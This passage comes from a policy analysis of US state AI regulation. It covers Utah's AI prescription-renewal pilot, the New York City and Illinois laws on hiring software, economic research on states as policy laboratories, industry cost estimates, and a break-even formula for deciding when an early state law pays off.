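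The American College of Physicians, a doctors' association, argues that agreement rates alone do not show that the tool is safe to use independently. The main reason is that serious harms can be too rare to appear in a small group of patients. If none of the first 250 patients is seriously harmed, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, using the standard rule of dividing three by the number of patients. After 1,250 patients without serious harm, the limit falls to about 0.24%, or roughly one patient in 400, which would still be far too high for a service that renews blood pressure tablets for a whole state. As long as a doctor approves every prescription, the absence of harm is evidence about the safety of the AI and the doctor together.

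The contract lists what to measure, such as agreement between doctors and the AI, but sets no threshold for moving the pilot to the next stage. The French camera trial also had no such threshold. In Utah, the office decides when the company has shown enough. This gives the office flexibility but makes it hard for the medical board, or anyone else, to argue that the pilot has failed.

### What Utah cannot waive

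Both contracts state that federal law still applies. US states license medical practitioners, while the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs and medical devices, including some software. Doctronic regards its AI as part of the practice of medicine, which would put it under Utah's authority. Some experts think it falls under the FDA's. The company's executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the agency's permission.

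Utah's pilot currently depends on federal restraint. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), federal law technically does not let AI programs handle prescriptions, but the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. New FDA leadership could decide otherwise, and Utah's promise not to prosecute would then be no defence against federal enforcement.

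The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, would let AI prescribe drugs under federal conditions. The law firm Quarles suggests in *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* that the bill could displace Utah's programme, but also notes that it would require a state to authorise the technology first. On that reading, the bill would add a federal test, and each state would still choose whether to allow AI prescribing.

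Quarles also wonders whether Utah's pilot is the kind of fragmentation that Executive Order 14365 opposes. That seems unlikely, because the order targets state laws that burden AI companies, and Utah is relieving them of burdens. The 2025 moratorium would have made the same distinction, stopping New York City's audits and sparing Utah's waivers, regardless of what anyone had learned from either.

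### Did Illinois learn from New York?

Illinois passed a hiring law, HB 3773, in 2024, after New York City had begun enforcing its own, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the summary in the Illinois General Assembly's *IL HB3773*, the law makes it a civil rights violation for an employer to use AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups, or to use zip codes as a proxy for them. It covers decisions from recruitment to dismissal, according to Crowell's *Artificial Intelligence in Employment Update* (2024). Employers must also give notice when AI "influences or facilitates" a decision, according to the law blog Workplace Privacy Report.

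| | New York City | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Which tools | Those whose output outweighs other factors, replaces them or overrules them | Any AI that influences or facilitates the decision |
| Which decisions | Hiring and promotion | Also training, discipline, dismissal and terms of employment |
| Bias audit | Every year, with a public summary | None |
| Biased results | Must be published | Illegal |

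Illinois's law avoids New York's problem with scope. A recruiter who gives a score 40% of the weight would have to tell applicants about it in Chicago but not in Manhattan. But Illinois does not require the audit, the part of Local Law 144 that was meant to produce evidence. If the company in the worked example hired in Chicago, its 0.65 ratio for Black women could help to prove a violation, but nobody would have to calculate it. New York requires the calculation but attaches no consequence to the result.

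There is little sign that Illinois's lawmakers based their approach on New York's experience. They passed their bill more than a year before the comptroller's audit appeared. *Null Compliance* was available in time, but the bill's broad wording could equally have come from the state's human rights law, which already covered discriminatory effects. Illinois did not reject audits in general, since it now requires them of frontier developers. Colorado had the comptroller's findings when it rewrote its law in 2026, dropping its yearly assessments and adopting no audit. Business opposition to the cost is a likelier reason for those changes than the findings. National Law Review (2026) groups the New York audit with the Illinois law and a new Connecticut law as part of one trend towards transparency, but the trend is towards telling applicants about the software rather than testing it.

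New York's evidence is still useful to a legislature that wants audits. The obvious remedy is to require employers to report every tool that scores applicants and briefly explain why they think any of them are exempt. Regulators could then check the list and tell whether a missing audit reflects a claimed exemption or a possible violation.

Other states have copied Utah's method. Texas and Wyoming can also waive rules for AI companies, and Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026) names Arizona and Delaware as other states with sandbox programmes. Lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have gone further by introducing bills to license AI medical services permanently, before Utah has published any results from unsupervised renewals.

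Utah's pilots are meant to inform its own lawmakers. *Utah is studying AI in the wild today* (Banta, 2026) describes officials using the pilots to work out which rules may be necessary. The office's first subject, mental health, offers a modest precedent, since the legislature passed a law on mental health chatbots in 2025. Timing will make prescribing a harder test. If the 2027 sunset date stands, the act will expire about three months before the acne pilot is due to finish, and legislators will have to decide in their winter session whether to renew it, with only a few months of data on acne.

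## Measuring the costs and benefits of legislating first

A single law, such as New York City's audit rule or France's camera trial, cannot show whether legislating first is usually worthwhile. Economists and political scientists have studied the general question for decades, mostly using models and evidence from other fields. Industry groups, think tanks and a Californian agency have produced estimates for AI rules specifically.

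### States as laboratories

In 1932 the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that required a licence to make and sell ice. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, writing that a state may "serve as a laboratory" and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country" (quoted in Center for the Study of Federalism, *New State Ice Company v. Liebmann (1932)*). Supporters of state AI laws still use this argument.

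Rose-Ackerman (1980), in *Risk Taking and Reelection*, argued that politicians often have good reason not to go first, whereas Brandeis assumed that some state would want to. Politicians can lose the next election if their policy fails, and if the policy succeeds in a neighboring state, they can copy it without taking that risk. Economists call this second problem free-riding.

In *Political decentralization and policy experimentation*, Cai and Treisman (2007) model free-riding among three districts. To illustrate free-riding with invented numbers, suppose a new rule on hiring software has a 40% chance of success. A state that tries the rule gains 10 a year if it succeeds and loses 12 if it fails, while a state that copies a neighbour's success gains 9. States can try the rule in year one, then keep, drop or copy it in year two.

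A state that tries the rule alone can expect to lose 3.2 in the first year and gain 4 in the second, for a net gain of 0.8. Once one state is trying it, a second state can expect to gain about 3.0 by testing its own version but 3.6 by waiting to copy. One state therefore goes first and the other two wait, for a combined expected gain of 8. If all three tested different versions, their combined expected gain would be about 12.8.

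Cai and Treisman conclude that separate local governments usually experiment too little and that central governments often experiment too much, because national politicians can place risky trials in districts whose votes they don't need. Central governments can run local trials, as Britain did with well over 100 pilot schemes in the five years before a 2003 survey. Congress could test different AI rules in different states, but it has not done so.

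American states are testing far fewer AI rules than the number of bills suggests. They introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). But many AI bills don't test any rules. Langehennig and Roney (2026) examined 3,124 state AI bills and found that one in four only set up studies, task forces or reports. Gluck, Do and Rice (2025), in *The State of State AI*, counted 210 bills in 2025 that could affect private companies. When they published in October, governors had signed eleven and had yet to decide on nine. If all nine became law, the total would be twenty, which may be too few or too many, since nobody knows the ideal number.

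The evidence on whether seeking re-election discourages policy experiments is mixed. Bernecker, Boyer and Gathmann, in *The Role of Electoral Incentives for Policy Innovation*, studied state welfare policy before and after the 1996 federal reform. Governors who could not run again experimented more than those seeking re-election, which fits Rose-Ackerman's argument. But governors with strong electoral support experimented less than those with little, although they presumably had less to fear from failure. Too few governors have signed the main AI laws to draw a conclusion from them. Polis and Newsom could not run again, while Hochul could and still signed, after weakening the bill.

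### A tournament between states

*Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2013) examines which policies states choose to try, as well as how many. In its model, two districts with different preferences each pick a policy and decide whether to invest in making it work. An investment succeeds with probability p. One district's trial helps the other only if it succeeds and the other's own trial fails, which happens with probability p(1 − p). That is 25% if p is 0.5 but only 9% if p is 0.9, so districts learn most from each other's trials when the outcomes are most uncertain.

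The two districts would do best together by trying policies fairly close to each other's preferences, so that either could adopt the other's success. Left alone, each instead picks a policy that suits its neighbour badly, so that the neighbour has nothing attractive to copy and has to run its own trial.

This changes if both districts know that a central government will later impose one policy on everyone. Each then wants its own policy chosen, so it may invest more and pick a policy the other could accept. Callander and Harstad call this a "policy tournament". Harmonisation hurts the district that has to adopt a policy it likes less, but expecting it can improve the trials beforehand. Andrews (2015), in a Stanford article on the research, gives the example of the Massachusetts health insurance law, whose main elements Congress took up in the Affordable Care Act.

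The frontier AI laws look partly like such a tournament. New York rewrote its law to resemble California's, and Newsom promoted SB 53 as a blueprint for others. But the incentive to compete depends on the higher level of government choosing the policy that worked. The 2025 moratorium would have adopted none of the states' laws, which gives states no reason to compete. The federal draft of June 2026 adopted the states' approach. But at that point New York's law had not yet taken effect and Illinois's governor had not yet signed his state's bill, so the draft's sponsors could not have chosen the approach for its results.

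There may also have been little to learn from the laws that passed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of state and international approaches, concludes that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. A law that mostly requires what large developers already do is almost certain to succeed, so p(1 − p) in Callander and Harstad's model is close to zero.

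### Unrepresentative trials

Even a state willing to experiment may produce misleading results. The best evidence comes from China, where the central government tries many policies in a few places before deciding whether to extend them nationwide. Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, used 19,812 official documents to reconstruct 633 such trials since 1980. For each trial, they compared income per person in the places chosen and the places left out, measured in the year before the trial.

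In 80.7% of the trials, the chosen places were richer on average. In about half, Wang and Yang could reject the hypothesis that the places were representative. Ambitious local politicians were also keen to make their trials succeed. Local governments spent almost 5% more on the relevant policy area during a trial, but not when the policy went national.

The central government did not fully correct for any of this. Trials in richer places were more likely to become national policy, and so were trials in places that received unexpected land revenue at the time, which had nothing to do with the policy's merits. After policies launched nationally, places that resembled the trial sites benefited most. Still, 46.1% of the trials never led to a national policy.

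Chinese ministries often choose the trial sites, whereas American states decide for themselves whether to go first. Wang and Yang note that DellaVigna and Kim found only limited selection bias among the US states that lead on new policies. AI may be an exception, since Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) found in *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* that younger, wealthier, Democratic-leaning states lead on AI legislation. *Investigating the Politics and Content of US State Artificial Intelligence Legislation* links rising unemployment and inflation to less AI policymaking. The early evidence may therefore come mostly from states with healthy budgets and capable regulators, and a poorer state that copies their laws could get worse results.

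Extra effort could distort the results of AI pilots too. Utah's office watches a handful of companies closely, which no regulator could do for every clinic in the country. Special conditions can also make a technology look worse than it is, as heavy policing did with France's cameras during the Olympics.

States also rarely design their laws so that their effects can be measured. In *Federal Laboratories of Democracy*, Wiseman and Owen explain that a policy experiment needs some control for other influences, systematic data collection and repetition, which state laws usually lack. They argue that federal agencies have sometimes done better, for instance in decades of soil conservation trials on farms. Researchers were lucky to be able to judge NetzDG by comparing Germany with Austria, since the law was not designed for such a comparison.

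### How early laws spread

The "California effect" is the spread of a large state's rules beyond its borders. It can happen when companies apply the strictest rule everywhere because one version of a product is cheaper than several. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects frontier developers to follow the state laws beyond those states, much as global companies chose to follow the EU's data protection law worldwide. The effect is much less likely for hiring software, because an employer can audit the tool it uses in Manhattan and publish the result without doing the same in Dallas.

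Legislatures can also spread a law by copying it. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026) looks for copied text by comparing 1,804 state and federal AI bills, introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025, with three model bills, which are templates that interest groups write for legislators. A bill counted as highly similar if it closely matched at least ten of a template's sentences.

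Twelve bills matched a template from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. Nine matched one that Workday, a human resources software company, reportedly wrote, and four matched one from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group. Together, these make up at most 25 bills, or 1.4% of the total. The matches with Workday's template fell from five in 2024 to one in early 2025, perhaps because of critical press coverage. The closest copy was a 2024 civil rights bill on AI in Congress, which followed the Lawyers' Committee template almost sentence by sentence but left out its part on data security.

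This is only an indirect test of the California effect. None of the templates is a Californian law, and the data end five months before Newsom signed SB 53. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, Kim compared more than 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2025 and found that most reuse of text happened within a state, as legislators reintroduced a failed bill in the next session or filed near-identical bills in the same one. A conference abstract, *Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, also reports that copying between states was rare and mostly involved definitions. It covers the same years and a similar number of bills, so it may not be independent confirmation.

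The counts suggest that a typical early AI law has few direct imitators. But the counts understate the influence of the frontier laws, because laws in just three states were enough to shape the federal proposals. Copied definitions also matter more than their length suggests, because they determine how much compliance work a company can reuse.

Early laws can also make higher-level regulation more likely, an effect that counts of copied text would miss. DeShazo and Freeman (2007), in *Timing and Form of Federal Regulation*, argue that state rules drive companies to ask Congress for a single national law that overrides them, which they call defensive preemption. In an earlier example, the car and soft coal industries sought uniform federal air pollution standards when they faced inconsistent and increasingly strict state laws. DeShazo and Freeman add that state action on climate change also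 left supporters of regulation dissatisfied, because it did not go far enough. Both groups then turned to Congress, which made a federal law more likely.

The AI debate has followed this pattern. Industry sought a ceiling in 2025, supporters of regulation wanted federal duties, and by mid-2026 several bills offered both. The low rate of copying is also consistent with it, since companies that face many dissimilar bills have more reason to want one rule. But demand for a federal law does not guarantee one. DeShazo and Freeman thought US climate legislation would probably soon include a cap-and-trade system. The House passed such a bill in 2009, but the Senate never did, and the states that had acted early kept their own programmes.

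### Estimates of the cost

Official impact assessments are the best place to start, because an agency has to explain its method and consider benefits as well as costs. California requires one for major regulations. Behnke, Chang and other economists prepared the August 2024 *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* for the state's privacy agency, covering draft rules on automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits.

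The California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) estimated the benefits to businesses at $1.5 billion in 2027 and an average of almost $19 billion a year over ten years, all from fewer cybercrimes. The agency also expected consumers to gain from greater transparency and less discrimination, but found no reliable data for estimating how much. The total therefore leaves out the value of preventing harms such as losing a job to biased software. For rules on automated decisions, even the official assessment cannot show whether the benefits exceed the costs.

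Most of the other figures come from groups that oppose state AI laws. Crenshaw, for the US Chamber of Commerce, cites a forecast of Colorado's losses by the Common Sense Institute, a think tank. The Chamber used that forecast to estimate the cost of similar laws nationwide. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, modelled the effect of strict AI rules on its own state. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive. It claimed a large saving for the federal government in *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws*, and a smaller one in a separate post.

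| Source | Estimate | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Institute, cited by Crenshaw | Colorado loses 40,000 jobs and $7 billion of output | The 2024 Colorado law takes effect |
| James Madison Institute | Florida loses $38 billion of activity a year for ten years | Floridians must comply with strict rules from their own state, other states or both |
| CCIA, larger estimate | Preemption saves the federal government about $600 billion by 2035 | Preemption speeds up AI use, which raises productivity, GDP and tax revenue |
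| CCIA, smaller estimate | $204 billion of extra tax revenue over ten years | GDP rises by $1.2 trillion, and 17% of that goes to the Treasury |

The two CCIA estimates are hard to reconcile. Of the $600 billion, $39 billion comes from cheaper procurement and $561 billion from higher tax receipts. If the Treasury again receives 17% of any extra GDP, $561 billion implies a GDP gain of about $3.3 trillion, nearly three times the $1.2 trillion in CCIA's other post. The $600 billion estimate depends almost entirely on how much growth CCIA assumes preemption would produce.

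Nobody can check the Colorado forecast against what happened because the law never took effect. Extending it to the whole country also assumes that every state passes the same demanding law. The result is an estimate of the cost of strict regulation, and a single federal law with the same text would cost about as much. To measure the cost of a patchwork, researchers would have to compare many different laws with one uniform law of equal strictness, and none of these estimates does that. The Florida study comes closest because it counts rules from other states, but it also compares strict rules with lighter ones.

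Crenshaw argues for preemption by citing the more than 1,100 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2025. That count is a poor measure of the burden on companies, because they have to do little about a failed bill beyond tracking it.

Nobody appears to have measured what companies spent on complying with two successive AI laws, or how much of the earlier work they could reuse. The nearest evidence is the German government's expectation that replacing NetzDG would not reduce platforms' workload. There is also no estimate of how many biased rejections an early AI law prevented, or of what later lawmakers gained from its results. A legislature can still use its own assumptions to work out how long an early law would have to apply before its benefits exceeded its costs.

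### A break-even calculation

Suppose an early law brings a benefit of b each year, after subtracting companies' running costs. Companies pay a one-off cost, C, to comply with it, and can reuse a share, r, of that work when the higher-level law arrives. The early law is also worth L as a lesson for later lawmakers.

If the legislature waits, companies pay their one-off costs only when the higher-level law arrives. If it acts early, they pay now and later redo the part they cannot reuse. The extra cost of acting early is therefore (1 − r)C. The early law pays if its yearly benefits plus the lesson exceed that cost, which happens when the gap between the two laws is longer than:

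((1 − r)C − L) / b years

All the numbers below are invented, and the units could be millions of dollars. Let b be 10 and C be 30. If companies can reuse half of their work and the lesson is worth nothing, the early law needs a gap of (0.5 × 30) / 10, or 1.5 years. If they can reuse nothing, it needs three years. The table adds a case in which the lesson is worth 5.

| Share of work reusable (r) | Break-even gap if L = 0 | Break-even gap if L = 5 |
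|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 years | 0.1 years |
| 0.5 | 1.5 years | 1.0 year |
| 0.2 | 2.4 years | 1.9 years |
| 0 | 3.0 years | 2.5 years |

If the two laws define covered systems differently, r falls. Suppose the reusable half of a company's work consists of documents and tests for each AI system it uses, and the later law covers only 40% of the documented systems. The company can now reuse 6 of the 30 it spent instead of 15, so r falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and the break-even gap grows from 1.5 years to 2.4. A legislature can keep r high by copying the definitions in a higher-level draft, though the draft may change, as Spain's sandbox decree shows.

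Postponing the higher-level law lengthens the gap between the two laws. Suppose a hypothetical national law on hiring software had started in August 2025, when companies expected the AI Act's duties a year later. With r at 0.5, the law would have gained 10 and cost 15, a net loss of 5. The EU's sixteen-month delay stretched the gap to two years and four months, turning that loss into a net gain of about 8. With r at 0, the law would still have had a net loss of about 7.

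A legislature cannot know whether the higher-level law will be delayed, but it can estimate the odds. If it had thought in 2025 that a sixteen-month delay was as likely as none, the average gap between the two laws would have been 20 months, slightly more than the 18 months its own law needed to pay off. If the higher-level law never arrives, companies cannot reuse their work to comply with it, so the earlier law needs the full three years to pay off. It can take that long if the state keeps it in force.

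The gap between the early law and higher-level regulation starts when the early law takes effect. A law that never took effect, like Colorado's first one, therefore has no yearly benefits to set against what companies spent preparing for it.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats the length of the gap as independent of the early law. If DeShazo and Freeman are right, a strict state law makes the federal law arrive sooner, which leaves less time for the state law's benefits to outweigh its costs. Its supporters may want that if the federal law is a good one. The formula also has no term for an early law's effect on the content of the higher-level law, which could do far more good or harm than a few years of local protection.

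The answer also depends on whose benefits count. Suppose the lesson from a law is worth 10 to the whole country but only 1 to the state that passes it. With r at 0.5, the country breaks even after six months and the state after about seventeen. This is another form of Rose-Ackerman's free-riding problem, and federal grants for early laws that produce good public data could reduce it. Costs can also spill over state borders, and the state that passes the law has no reason to count those costs.

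L can be negative. If a trial takes place under unusually favourable conditions and other governments copy the policy because of it, they may end up worse off than if the trial had never happened. Wang and Yang's results suggest that even a government that routinely runs trials faces this risk.

Assuming a constant b is also unrealistic. Regulators need time to hire staff and write rules, so the benefits may be small in the first year, and weak enforcement can keep them small. If b were 2 instead of 10, the required gap would rise from 1.5 years to 7.5. If the law did more harm than good each year, no gap would be long enough unless the lesson was valuable.

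Governments also have to pay for implementation and sometimes litigation. Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* reports that a California bill on algorithmic discrimination stalled partly because it was projected to cost $20 million to implement when the state had a $32 billion deficit. In the worked example, a one-off public cost of 5 would raise the break-even gap from 1.5 years to 2.

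The formula also adds up gains and losses that fall on different people. It expresses both a rejected applicant's benefit from having an error corrected and a software vendor's cost for an extra audit in money, but the vendor's cost is much easier to estimate. A legislature that counts only what it can measure will therefore tend to wait, even when the people an early law would protect have the most to lose.
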